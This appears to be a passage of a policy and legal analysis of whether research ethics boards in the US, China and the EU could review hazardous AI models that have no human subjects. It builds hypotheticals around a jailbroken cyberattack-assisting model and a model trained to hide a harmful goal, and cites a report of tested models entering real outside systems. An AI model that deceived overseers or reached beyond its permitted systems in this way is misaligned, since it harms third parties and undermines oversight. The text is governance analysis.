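| Committees must consider them (8) | Canada, China, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| The rules say that committees may consider them (3) | Australia, Lebanon, Poland |
| The rules neither require nor prohibit it (10) | Argentina, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea |
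| Committees may not consider them (1) | United States |

The United States was also the only country that prohibited committees from considering a study's effects after the research period. Argentina, Germany and Mexico required committees to consider these effects, and the other 18 countries permitted it.

Whether a country permits committees to consider societal implications is a poor guide to whether they do. In ten of the 13 permissive countries, the scholars inferred permission from broad wording and the lack of a ban. Committees in Israel, the Netherlands and Qatar commonly consider societal implications, while those in France usually do not.

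The scholars were more divided on whether existing committees are the right bodies for this work. Those from 13 countries said yes, six said no and three were unsure. The scholars from China and Nigeria said no, even though both countries require their committees to do it. The doubters mentioned a lack of resources, differences between committees, and other bodies better suited to it. The Argentine scholar, who was unsure, wrote that most committees there lack the expertise, staff, time and budget.

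These answers are expert opinions, and Rothstein and colleagues warn that other specialists in the same country might read the law differently. The lead authors also sent the experts sample answers for the United States, which may have influenced how they framed their own.

The survey's bigger limitation for hazardous models is that it covered only biomedical research with human subjects. A committee in a permissive country might be allowed to consider society as a whole and still never review Case A or Case B. A duty to consider health equity also doesn't clearly include the danger that someone steals a model.

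### China's rules for research without human subjects

In China, a project can need ethics review because it might harm people outside the study. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which took effect on December 1, 2023, cover research on humans and laboratory animals, as the rules in many countries do. They also cover work that directly involves neither, if it may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

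Universities, research institutes and companies must set up a committee if they work in a field such as AI and their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including scientists from the relevant field and people with a background in subjects such as ethics and law. Decisions require a two-thirds vote of the members present. The committee can later suspend or end a project it approved.

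In 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies added measures specifically for AI. The Chinese text, which the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), is dated March 20, and the measures took effect that day. The ministry announced them on April 3, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

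The AI measures apply to research and development in China that may pose much the same risks, as well as risks to human dignity. According to an unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the project leader sends the committee a risk assessment, an emergency plan, and a plan that describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected users. An institution whose committee isn't capable of reviewing an application can send it to an outside service center.

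The committee weighs the project's value against its risks. It also considers bias, privacy, transparency, record-keeping, whether the system can withstand interference, and whether users can control it. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse.

China Electronics News lists three kinds of AI work that also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
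- models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or steer social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

All three were already on the 2023 list, alongside four kinds of biomedical research. A government department sets up a panel of at least five experts to check the first committee's opinion, and two-thirds of the panel must approve. The first committee must then base its final decision on the panel's opinion.

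China's ethics review rules serve political purposes as well as safety. An earlier draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required committees to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, according to a summary by Georgetown University's translators. A committee that can refuse a project to protect "public order" could presumably block a study of censorship as easily as a hazardous model. Anyone who wants to copy the Chinese rules on scope would need to leave out that power.

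### What the European Union asks of projects it funds

The EU attaches ethics appraisal to its research funding. Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027, requires applicants to identify all foreseeable ethics issues in a project's objective, implementation and "likely impact". In slides on the program's rules, IGLO (2021) listed AI as a new category of ethics issue.

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) asks applicants to complete a table of yes-or-no questions and explain any "yes". The questions do not depend on whether the project has human participants. One asks whether the project develops, deploys or uses AI. Another asks whether the AI could harm society or the environment, through its intended applications or "plausible alternative uses". An applicant who answers yes to the second question must justify the need for the technology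 and explain how the project will reduce the harm, including after deployment.

Under the guide, applicants should also consider whether someone could use their materials, methods, technology or knowledge for unethical purposes, or cause harm by modifying them. If so, they must assess the risk and explain how they will prevent misuse. The guide suggests measures such as using dummy data and publishing only part of the results. The European Commission's *Guidance note — potential misuse of research* (2024) adds that a project might appoint a security officer or a security advisory board.

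In *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation on Horizon Europe, Fernandez-Ranada (2026) explained that a security screening, separate from the ethics review, covers results that criminals or terrorists could adapt. Ethics reviewers handle other misuse, such as surveillance tools that could curtail civil liberties. A jailbroken model that helps with cyberattacks would therefore mainly concern the security reviewers, though the applicants would still have to answer the ethics questions about AI.

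According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two ethics experts screen shortlisted proposals, except those already cleared or sent straight to a fuller assessment. If they find serious or complex issues, at least four outside experts assess the proposal. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) gives potential misuse as an example of such an issue.

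The assessors can add binding requirements to the grant agreement, require the researchers to appoint an independent ethics adviser, and order checks while the project is running. They can refuse clearance only after a second assessment, and if they refuse it, the EU cannot fund the proposal.

This appraisal doesn't apply to projects funded by a company or a national agency. How those projects are handled depends on the country and the university. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU), for example, handles AI under its rules on good scientific conduct and data protection, according to DTU's *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*. The document leaves dual-use concerns to the EU program's security provisions.

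### The AI Act's research exemption

The EU also regulates AI directly through its AI Act, but the Act mostly excludes laboratory research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

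A European group could therefore build the models in Cases A and B and test them in its laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements. Other EU law, including data protection law, would still apply.

Case E, in which an AI agent posts on a live forum, is less certain. If the experiment counts as real-world testing, the group could not rely on Article 2(8) and would have to argue that it built and used the agent only for research. A group that put the jailbroken model from Case A online for anyone to use would also find it harder to argue that the model was only for research.

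Researchers funded by Horizon Europe must answer its ethics questions even if their project is exempt from the AI Act, because doing so is a condition of the grant. They may have to explain to the EU's experts how someone might misuse their results.

### Case A in China and Europe

Unlike a US group, a group that carried out Case A at a Chinese university, or at an EU university with a Horizon Europe grant, could face an ethics review.

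| | Chinese university | EU university with a Horizon Europe grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The project leader assesses the risks and applies to the university's committee if the project is within the rules | The applicants answer "yes" to the question about AI and describe the risks |
| Who reviews the project? | The committee, possibly followed by an expert panel | Ethics experts, and security reviewers if criminals could use the results |
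| What would they ask? | Is the research worth the risk? Who will use the model, and do logs record its use? What is the emergency plan? | Why does the group need this model? How could someone misuse it? Should the group publish all the results? |
| What can they do? | Refuse permission to start, or stop the work later | Attach conditions to the grant or, after a second assessment, block the funding |
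| What if the group goes ahead without approval? | The authorities can impose penalties | It loses the EU's money but may be able to find another funder |

The Chinese group would have to judge whether its model is risky enough to need review. If the model only swears, the group might reasonably decide that it isn't, or the committee might use a simplified procedure with two members. If the model gives accurate instructions for a biological weapon, the risk to life and health is hard to deny.

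It is less clear whether the group would also need the expert panel. The category of systems that "can mobilize public opinion" could include any capable chatbot that writes propaganda on request, or only systems that people build or deploy to influence the public. The rules also let a project skip the panel if it already faces government registration or approval that includes an ethics check. A company's public chatbot might qualify for that exception, but a jailbroken model that never leaves the laboratory probably would not.

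Both systems' questions mostly suit products that people will use, so they don't fit a hazardous research model very well. A Chinese committee asks whether a system is transparent and controllable. The model in Case B would do badly on both, since the researchers trained it to hide a harmful goal. The European guide describes systems that deceive people or cause physical harm as potentially "inherently problematic", and does not discuss building one to study it. Sensible reviewers would probably look at the controls around the model instead, but they would have to decide for themselves what those controls should be.

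Neither set of questions mentions model weights. A Chinese committee could ask about theft of the weights when it reads the emergency plan, and European reviewers could ask when they read the plan for preventing misuse, but they might not ask if the plan is vague.

A US laboratory could face some of these questions through a foreign partner. According to the University of Ljubljana, if the laboratory joined a Horizon Europe project, the grant holder would be responsible for ensuring that a third party's work met the ethics requirements. China's 2023 measures require an international project within their scope to pass the ethics reviews that each partner's country prescribes. For Case A, this would add little on the American side because the Common Rule prescribes no review.

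### Evidence from practice

There is little evidence on how well these rules work. Rothstein and colleagues report that in most countries it is generally unknown how often ethics committees consider societal and long-term implications, how rigorous they are, or whether doing so has changed a project. Their survey compared what committees must or may do, so it does not show whether research in the other 21 countries is safer.

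China has only just finished testing its AI rules. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a pilot ran in selected cities from June 1 to November 30, 2026, with summary reports due from the cities afterwards. MIIT was to track the reviews every month, so it should have figures on how many projects committees changed or refused, though these may not cover many projects like Case A. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the growing risks behind the pilot, both problems with products already in use.

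European reviewers have been reviewing AI proposals for longer, but it is not clear how many they have changed or turned down. Their main guide dates from July 2021, before ChatGPT was released and when the AI Act was only a proposal. Fernandez-Ranada was still teaching from it in March 2026.

The EU also stopped requiring applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships to address the technical robustness of AI systems in the section on scientific excellence, according to the Marie Sklodowska-Curie Actions blog (2025). Applicants still had to answer "yes" to the AI question in the ethics section and explain the implications of their work.

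## Reasons for widening the boards' mandate, and the legal means of doing it

Ethics reviewers in China and the EU can examine a hazardous model even if the project has no human subjects. Some American researchers want review boards to consider people other than a study's subjects. But most are worried about biased algorithms and intrusive uses of data, so only some of their arguments apply to the jailbroken model in Case A.

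Widening a board's mandate could mean letting it review projects without human subjects, or letting it consider harm to people outside the study in the projects it already reviews. Case A would need both changes. It has no human subjects, so a board that had to review it but could consider only risks to subjects would have no grounds to object.

### Stopping a project before it starts

The practical argument for using review boards is that they already exist. A typical research university has one, with staff, an application form and the power to refuse permission before any work begins. Early review matters for a hazardous model because anyone who has copied the weights can keep them, even if the university later objects.

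Review at publication comes too late because the model already exists by then. For example, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began asking researchers to discuss their work's possible effects on society when they submit a paper. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics that opposes giving boards more to do. They describe the boards as overburdened and short of resources, with members who get too little training and may not know the regulations they apply. They add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with review boards protects participants.

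These are serious complaints, and boards may also lack the expertise and time to judge models. Still, an imperfect committee with the power to stop a dangerous project is more useful than a well-informed one without it. But a board's power to stop work comes from the human-subjects rules, so it would need another legal basis to stop Case A.

### People the definition misses

Many arguments for widening the boards' mandate start from people whom researchers have studied without treating them as human subjects. *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) described a growing mismatch between data science and research ethics rules that came from biomedicine. Federal agencies were then revising the Common Rule, and according to a summary by the research institute Data & Society, the paper showed that the proposed changes would not address certain harms from research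 on public data sets.

Two of the cases that Metcalf and Crawford examined show how this happens. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook changed what almost 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread online. Cornell University's board decided that it did not need to review its researchers' part in the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the researchers had seen only the results. In 2016, researchers used the locations of artworks to help identify the pseudonymous artist Banksy. The data were public, so a US board would probably have decided that the study involved no human subjects.

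In both cases, though, the researchers were studying the people affected, so a better definition of "human subject" might have protected those people. It would not protect a hospital patient whose records are locked by someone using a stolen model, because no researcher was studying that patient.

*Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2020) gives an example closer to Case A, a study that predicted people's sexual orientation from their online behavior. The study poses a risk to many people in countries that outlaw gay relationships. Those people need not have been in the original data, because the danger comes from what a stranger could do with the study's method.

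Ferretti and colleagues also reviewed 49 guidelines on research with large health-related data sets. Only a few discussed whether review boards were the right bodies to oversee such research.

### Harm to groups

The most developed proposals concern harm to groups. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, argue that the long-range effects clause unnecessarily stops boards from considering such harm. Their main example is a system that used the cost of patients' past care to identify the sickest. Black patients had unequal access to care, so the system underestimated how ill they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

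Removing names from the data would not have prevented this, because the data would still have described the group. An algorithm can also put people in a group they don't recognize or don't want to be associated with, and a hospital or insurer may then treat them as members of it.

In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, Chapman, Quinn and colleagues (2025) identify three parts of the Common Rule to reconsider: how boards weigh risks and benefits, what researchers must tell participants, and when boards may waive consent. They want boards to consider group harm systematically and researchers to disclose it. The article drew 15 commentaries and the editorial by Waeiss and colleagues. In a reply, *Wanted, but Elusive*, Chapman (2025) explained that the main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, should be done.

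The editorial raises the same concern about groups but points out a problem with relying on consent. If a person refuses to join a study because it might harm their ethnic group, the study can still harm them as long as enough other members take part. Waeiss and colleagues also warn that researchers may consult the wrong group, such as a broad social category instead of the people the data describe.

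Consent cannot protect people from a hazardous model. A student who declines to take part in Case C is as exposed to a stolen jailbroken model as one who signs up, and so is everyone else in the city.

The proposed remedies transfer much less well. Researchers studying a genetic disease can ask patients' organizations what worries them, but the possible victims of a cyberattack have no organization and nothing in common until the attack happens. More representative training data would help with the biased health system, but it would not make a jailbroken model safer. A rule requiring boards to consider "the groups described in the data" would therefore not cover Case A, where the data describe nobody.

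### Researchers as judges of their own hazards

In Case A, the researchers can fill in a short worksheet, correctly decide that they have no human subjects, and start work. Nobody outside the group has to ask whether their server is secure. The researchers may be conscientious, but they want to finish the project and have probably grown used to a model that would alarm a newcomer.

This argument is stronger for hazardous models than for biased ones. A hospital or other buyer usually has to adopt a biased medical algorithm before it affects patients, so the buyer has a chance to notice the fault, whereas a jailbroken model can do harm as soon as someone willing to misuse it has a copy.

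Waeiss and colleagues reply that researchers have to be the main safeguard because only they are present at every stage of the work. They worry that a researcher who relies on a board will treat ethics as the board's problem. They would rather reward responsible behavior, for example by considering it in tenure decisions or providing extra grant money for costly precautions.

But the editorial also praises Stanford's separate ethics review, in which other faculty question a team's plans before the university releases the money. (Levi and Magnus, two of the editorial's four writers, also helped write the paper by Bernstein and colleagues that describes this review.) Stanford's process is a check by outsiders, even if it is meant to coach researchers. Waeiss and Chapman seem to disagree mainly about which outsiders should do the checking and how much of it should be compulsory.

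### What evidence of harm exists

Most of the examples in this debate involve privacy or discrimination. The biased health system was already a leading product, so a university review board would probably never have seen it.

The AI company Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that models under test had entered real outside systems, which shows that an experiment on a hazardous model can harm people who have no part in it. University groups also test AI agents, and some presumably have fewer security staff than Anthropic.

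There is less evidence about universities' own models. Neither Doerr and Meeder nor Waeiss and colleagues give an example of a university-built model being stolen or causing damage outside the laboratory. The University of Minnesota's flawed Linux patches show that a computer science experiment can put strangers at risk, but the experiment did not involve a model.

A university can take precautions before an accident happens. Because it would be acting on a judgment about what could go wrong, it has reason to begin with requirements that take researchers little time and effort.

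### Reading the existing rule more broadly

The easiest legal change would be to reinterpret the rule without amending its text. Some board staff already do this with the long-range effects clause. Doerr and Meeder report that some professionals treat the clause as an absolute ban, while others think "should not" lets boards consider effects such as group harm on a limited basis. Some institutions have set up boards that can consider long-range effects. Little is known about how common each approach is, so Doerr and Meeder recommend a survey of boards.

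A flexible reading of the clause could help a board with Case C, which it already reviews, but could not give it jurisdiction over Case A, because the clause does not affect which projects need review.

To widen the boards' mandate, agencies or universities would have to reinterpret "human subject", probably starting with the word "identifiable" in its definition. Meeder and Doerr (2025) argue in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that researchers could re-identify almost all data, and that boards only make a show of concern for privacy when they check for names and addresses. They propose consulting the affected communities more. An agency that accepted their premise could instead decide that most supposedly anonymous private records are identifiable, and then many more machine learning projects would have human subjects.

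The University of Washington's wider reading, which covers some medical data, is a modest version of this. Under its AI guidance, the university reviews a system in stages, from early exploration to testing and then use in a clinical study. Among other things, the board checks whether the system has adequate security and whether it could disclose confidential information. These questions would be useful for any model, but the board can ask them here because the project uses patients' data.

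This makes identifiability a poor test for finding dangerous projects. It would give boards jurisdiction over a harmless program that predicts missed appointments from anonymous hospital records, but not over Case A, which uses invented text, or a model that designs viral proteins from viral genes.

HHS could go further and declare that anyone whom a model might injure is a human subject. That reading would contradict the rule's own definition and would be hard to justify under the statute behind the HHS rule, 42 U.S.C. 289. Congress told the department to require boards for "biomedical and behavioral research involving human subjects" in order to protect those subjects' rights. Fine-tuning a model to help with cyberattacks is neither biomedical nor behavioral research in any normal sense, and a hospital that someone later attacks with the model's help is not involved in the research.

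A court would probably reject such a reading, because this statute isn't very ambiguous on the point. Even when a statute is ambiguous, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what it means, without deferring to the agency that administers it.

### Amending the Common Rule

The agencies could instead change the regulation's text, after publishing a proposal and considering comments. Their last big attempt to widen the definition of "human subject" went badly.

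In 2011 HHS announced that it was considering changes to the rule, and in 2015 the agencies formally proposed to treat research on stored blood and tissue as human subjects research, even if the donor could not be identified. Researchers would have needed donors' consent for later studies unless a board waived it. The Congressional Research Service (2016) called the proposal a significant expansion of the rule. Meeder and Doerr link the idea to publicity about cases such as that of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells became a very profitable laboratory line without her knowledge.

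Researchers objected, partly because the requirement could have made existing collections unusable, and the agencies dropped it. The National Human Genome Research Institute noted that removing the provisions on specimens helped make the final rule much simpler than the proposal.

Even the most ambitious version of the plan did not treat anonymous data the same way. At a public meeting in 2015, OHRP officials repeatedly pointed out that the new consent requirement would not apply to data, and the office's director called the risks of such research "informational" rather than physical. The final rule reduced oversight of some data research by extending an exemption to records that hospitals had not yet collected.

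Researchers defeated a proposal about human tissue, and they would find it easier to defeat one about software that contains nothing from any person. HHS's current plan to revise the Common Rule is also deregulatory.

A successful amendment would have to change two separate parts of the rule, as the two cases with a jailbroken model show:

| Amendment | Case A: only software tests the model | Case C: students use the model |
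|---|---|---|
| Delete the long-range effects clause | Still no review | The board has more freedom to discuss misuse, but must still base the approval test on risks to subjects |
| Delete the clause and add harm to outsiders to the approval test | Still no review | The board can count the danger of theft |
| Require review of hazardous models, with the same approval test | The board reviews the project but has no risks to count | No change |
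| Require review of hazardous models and add harm to outsiders to the approval test, without the clause | The board can count the danger of theft | The board can count the danger of theft |

Chapman and colleagues' ideas are closest to the second row, although they concern groups. They would give boards more to consider in Case C but would not change Case A.

The statute is an obstacle here too, since HHS cannot use a law about human subjects to regulate everything a laboratory does. Supporters can fairly reply that the law on review boards applies to applicants for grants under the Public Health Service Act, and that agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted the Common Rule under other powers. The government also attaches conditions to research money for reasons unrelated to human subjects, as in its July 2026 policy on dangerous biology. The NSF, which funds all five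 hypothetical projects, might therefore require grant recipients to have hazardous models reviewed, if its own statutes allow this. It would not need to put the condition in the Common Rule, and keeping it separate would avoid a dispute over what a human subject is.

### New legislation and the free speech objection

Congress could settle the question of the boards' authority by passing a law that expressly covers hazardous models. States could also legislate. Doerr and Meeder name Maryland and New York as states that require institutions to apply the Common Rule to human-subjects research that has no federal funding. Those laws still apply only to research on human subjects, but a legislature that can extend review to privately funded studies can also redefine what needs review.

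A law would apply even to laboratories that take no government money. The free speech objection would be strongest against a law, because the government could not argue that researchers had accepted the condition in return for a grant.

Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia University, made the best-known case against review boards in *The New Censorship* (2004). In seventeenth-century England, printers needed a license to publish. Hamburger argues that review boards are a modern version of that system, because scholars must get permission before they question people and publish the answers. On this view, the First Amendment's ban on licensing the press should also protect research, and the government cannot avoid the ban by using federal money to make universities do the licensing.

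The argument is most persuasive for interviews, where the research consists of talking. It is much weaker for drug trials, because injecting someone with an experimental drug is not speech, even if the doctor plans to write about it.

Model-building falls somewhere between conduct and speech. Training a model, keeping it on a server and giving 40 students access to it all look like conduct. Publishing a paper about the results is plainly speech. Releasing the code or weights is harder to classify. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court could reasonably treat weights differently, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way.

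A legislature could reduce the risk of losing in court by regulating how laboratories keep hazardous models instead of what they say about them. Hamburger would probably still object to a requirement to get permission first. But requiring researchers to limit who can copy the weights is like requiring them to lock up a toxin, while requiring a committee to approve their paper is closer to his example of the printers' license. Requirements on release would need the most careful drafting.

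The government has more freedom, within limits, to set rules for research it funds. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded program. A grant condition on storing the model the grant paid for should be legally safer than one covering everything the researchers publish.

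### A university's own policy and academic freedom

A university can review its own laboratories without action by Congress or HHS. It employs the researchers and owns the servers, and it already decides who may use radioactive material or keep animals. The long-range effects clause does not prevent a review under the university's own policy, because it limits only the risks that a board should consider under the Common Rule.

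Some institutions already require review of projects that have no human subjects. Miami Dade College's *Standard Operating Procedures for Research Approval* sends all federally regulated research, with or without human subjects, to a second committee, which considers whether the research fits the college's priorities and values and whether it would unduly burden resources. These criteria don't concern public safety, but they show that an institution can judge research by standards the Common Rule does not contain.

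At Mercy University in New York, applicants answer questions on a form to find out whether a project is human-subjects research. Even if it isn't, they must submit the project to the board because, according to the form, the board has to check the classification and has "broader ethical responsibilities". But a later question on the form concerns risks to individuals or groups that may result from *participation* in the research. In Case A nobody participates, so the researchers could truthfully write "none".

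Faculty are likely to object to such policies on grounds of academic freedom. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has said since 1940 that teachers are entitled to full freedom in research and in publishing the results. In 2006 it recommended fully exempting interviews, surveys and observation in public places from board review when the subjects are autonomous adults.

Academic freedom does not allow a chemist to store explosives in an office. Similarly, a policy can limit where researchers keep a jailbroken model without telling them what to study or conclude. The academic freedom objection has more force if the committee can reject a project for any reason. It might then turn down a study because the results would embarrass a company that funds the university, and claim that the model is too dangerous. Written criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder.

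The law leaves universities fairly free to widen the boards' mandate. The First Amendment does not bind private universities, although their contracts with faculty may promise academic freedom. It does bind public universities, but in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000) a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia law that required state employees, including professors, to get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers. The court held that any constitutional right of academic freedom belonged to the university, not to individual professors.

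That decision binds federal courts in only a few states, and other judges have been more sympathetic to professors. When the Supreme Court limited free speech protection for public employees in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), it left open whether the same limits apply to scholarship and teaching. A public university would still be wise to limit itself to security and access.

Hamburger's argument is also weaker against a university's own policy than against a federal rule. He objects in part that the federal government uses funding to make universities license research. No federal agency requires a university to review Case A, so a university that reviews it does so by choice.

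### How Marymount University's policy works

Marymount University, a private Catholic university in Virginia, has adopted the policy that most directly removes the human-subjects requirement. Any research using artificial intelligence or machine learning must go to the review board, whether or not it involves human subjects, according to the university's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page. The university put this rule in a new edition of its board manual, approved on August 15, 2025.

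Read literally, the policy's phrase "using" AI covers a historian who has a chatbot transcribe old letters for research. Marymount University's *IRB Manual Major Changes Summary* (2025) describes the manual's section on AI more narrowly, as requiring review for training models and for secondary use of data. The historian might not need review under that description. Cases A and B would need review under either wording, because both groups train a model.

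The AI requirement may not cover class exercises, though a student who jailbreaks a model for homework could leave behind the same dangerous file as a professor who does it for a paper. Under Marymount University's *Classroom Projects* guidance, a class exercise generally needs no application if the students collect no identifying information and nobody will present or publish the results. The guidance does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the AI requirement overrides it.

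A researcher with a project like Case A would apply before starting. Under the new manual, the board's coordinator does a preliminary analysis and assigns the application, and the initial review takes 15 days. The board won't review an application with serious writing problems until the researcher fixes them. Only doctoral students may lead their own projects. In summer, a full board review requires extraordinary circumstances, such as an immediate threat to participants' safety, so a complicated project might have to wait until the fall.

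Marymount expects most AI projects to qualify for exemption, but "exempt" would be the wrong label for Case A. A letter stating that the project is not human-subjects research, which the board also issues, would be more accurate. If the review ends with that letter, however, the board has only confirmed that the researchers classified their project correctly, and nobody has considered the model's danger.

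The board's published standards don't help much. Marymount University's *Institutional Review Board* page lists the usual Common Rule criteria, which protect research subjects. The summary of changes adds de-identification and group harms as considerations for AI research. These are relevant to a biased health algorithm, but the summary does not mention theft or misuse of a model, or plans to release it.

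Formally, the board can reject research or stop it later. But in October 2025, after the new manual took effect, Marymount University still described the board's role as reviewing research involving human subjects. If the board rejected Case A because the model was dangerous, the researchers could fairly ask which standard they had failed to meet.

Marymount could address that by adding a few criteria of its own, such as who can copy the weights and whether the group will publish them. It would not need federal approval, and its researchers already have to apply even when their work involves no human subjects.

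## Whether review boards have the expertise and time to judge models

A university can require its board to review Cases A and B, as Marymount does for AI research. Someone on the board would then have to judge how dangerous each model is, which takes different skills than protecting the people in a study.

### What a reviewer would have to find out

The jailbroken model in Case A adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model that refuses just as rarely. To judge this, a reviewer would need to compare the altered model with the best jailbroken models online, and with ordinary web searches, on tasks such as writing malicious software. This is hard even for specialists. The large biology trial in Cambridge, for example, could have missed a real benefit from the models.

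The reviewer would also need to know how easily someone could rebuild the model. The fine-tuning run of about 4 × 10^18 operations, compared earlier with the state laws' threshold, would take about three hours on hardware that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a thief gains little by stealing the weights if the training examples are public. If the group spent a year writing the examples, or found a new way to remove refusals, the examples or the method may need more protection than the weights.

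To judge security, a reviewer has to find out who can log in, where the backups are and whether anyone would notice a large download. In Case B, the reviewer would also have to check the test environment, because a model trained to pursue a bad goal could do damage if it had tools and internet access.

The reviewer would then weigh these dangers against what researchers could learn from the experiment. Case B might help other researchers detect hidden goals. But they might learn the same thing from a smaller model, or from one that another laboratory has already built, and only someone who follows the research would know.

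### Board members and their training

The Common Rule does not require any board member to have these skills. A cardiologist, a nurse, a psychologist, a lawyer and a retired teacher with no tie to the university could form a lawful board.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world. Only a minority found that boards lacked the range of expertise needed for their work in general. Problems came up more often with unfamiliar or complex subjects, including data science. The search for studies took place in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so none covers how boards review recent language models.

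AI training for review boards has focused on the people whose data is used. One session of a 2024 HHS workshop covered regulatory terms, the identifiability of data and telling participants about AI. These topics would help a board with Case D, which uses private records, but not with Case A. *Ethical use of big data for healthy communities and a strong nation* (2024), an article on the US military health system, notes that most boards know more about complying with HIPAA than about cybersecurity.

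Some board staff have had to teach themselves about AI. Vanessa McCaffery, an administrator at Cornell University, called herself "kind of the AI nerd" on the board's staff, according to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024). Cornell's chief information security officer regularly attends board meetings and could presumably judge whether a server is secure. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the board at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said that boards treat most AI research like any other research. She also said that researchers often do not tell boards everything, partly to protect proprietary information.

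People interviewed in other countries described similar gaps. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), a study of health research committees in Tanzania, one official said most training covered conventional ethics and clinical trials. Researchers interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) complained that committees unfamiliar with AI were too cautious, which created delays without making anyone safer. Neither study can show how common these problems are, but they suggest a poorly prepared board could be too strict as easily as too lenient.

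Many AI researchers are not worried about the gap. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (2023), a literature review, reports that many thought their projects raised the same ethical issues as other research with large data sets. That is plausible for a project that analyzes patient records, but not for Case A, whose main danger has nothing to do with the data.

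### Whether boards judge the same study alike

There is no good measure of how well boards protect people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that OHRP and the FDA had not assessed how effective reviews are, partly because nobody has validated a way to do it. The two agencies oversee about 2,300 US boards. OHRP aims to make three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

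Researchers have instead compared how different boards handle the same study. Most of this evidence is old:

- Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one US study on improving care through 14 boards. Twelve used the faster procedure and two held a full meeting. Eleven sites had to document participants' consent and three did not.
- In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (2015), researchers sent two protocols to 34 boards. No board objected, but decisions took up to 130 days, with a median of 38.5.
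- *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (2020) reports approval times from one day to nearly a year for a study of brain injuries. Some boards did not accept that the study was purely observational.

National laws explain some of the differences among European boards, but the American boards were all applying much the same rules. The boards were also reviewing fairly familiar kinds of medical research. Boards would probably disagree more about a jailbroken model, because they have no approval criteria or past decisions to follow.

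### Review times and costs

AAHRPP accredits universities' programs for protecting research subjects. In 2021, the median academic institution among its members took 43.5 days to approve a study at a full board meeting, 22 days under the faster procedure and 12 days to confirm an exemption, according to AAHRPP (2022). AAHRPP counted the days from a complete application, so researchers may have waited longer. It has since started counting from the date of submission, according to University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026).

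Recent review times vary widely. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs averaged 12 business days for exempt and expedited reviews, according to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* gives a median of 62 days for expedited review, up from 42 the year before, and 59 days for full board review.

More staff may speed up reviews. The University of Southern California's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024) reports that approval times fell by an average of 23% over five years while the staff grew from 17 to 23, though other changes could have contributed. Work habits may matter too. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* (2018) describes a committee that was slower than others at the same institution because it repeated scientific reviews already done. It caught up after its chair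 received training and figures on its performance.

The median institution in AAHRPP's data spent $670,000 a year on its boards and oversaw 1,721 active studies, or roughly $390 per study. The true cost is higher because much faculty time is unpaid. Only about a third of institutions paid their own employees for serving on a board, not counting chairs and vice chairs.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what had kept them from doing research with people. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), they rated complying with ethics requirements at about 1 on average, compared with 2.6 for lack of time. Technical researchers rated ethics compliance higher, at 1.6.

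This weakens the complaint that ethics review is a major obstacle, but the survey covered studies with human participants, which are slow anyway. One interviewee said that a computational benchmark could produce a good result in a few months. A six-week wait for a board's decision would take up a large part of such a project.

### The case against giving boards more work

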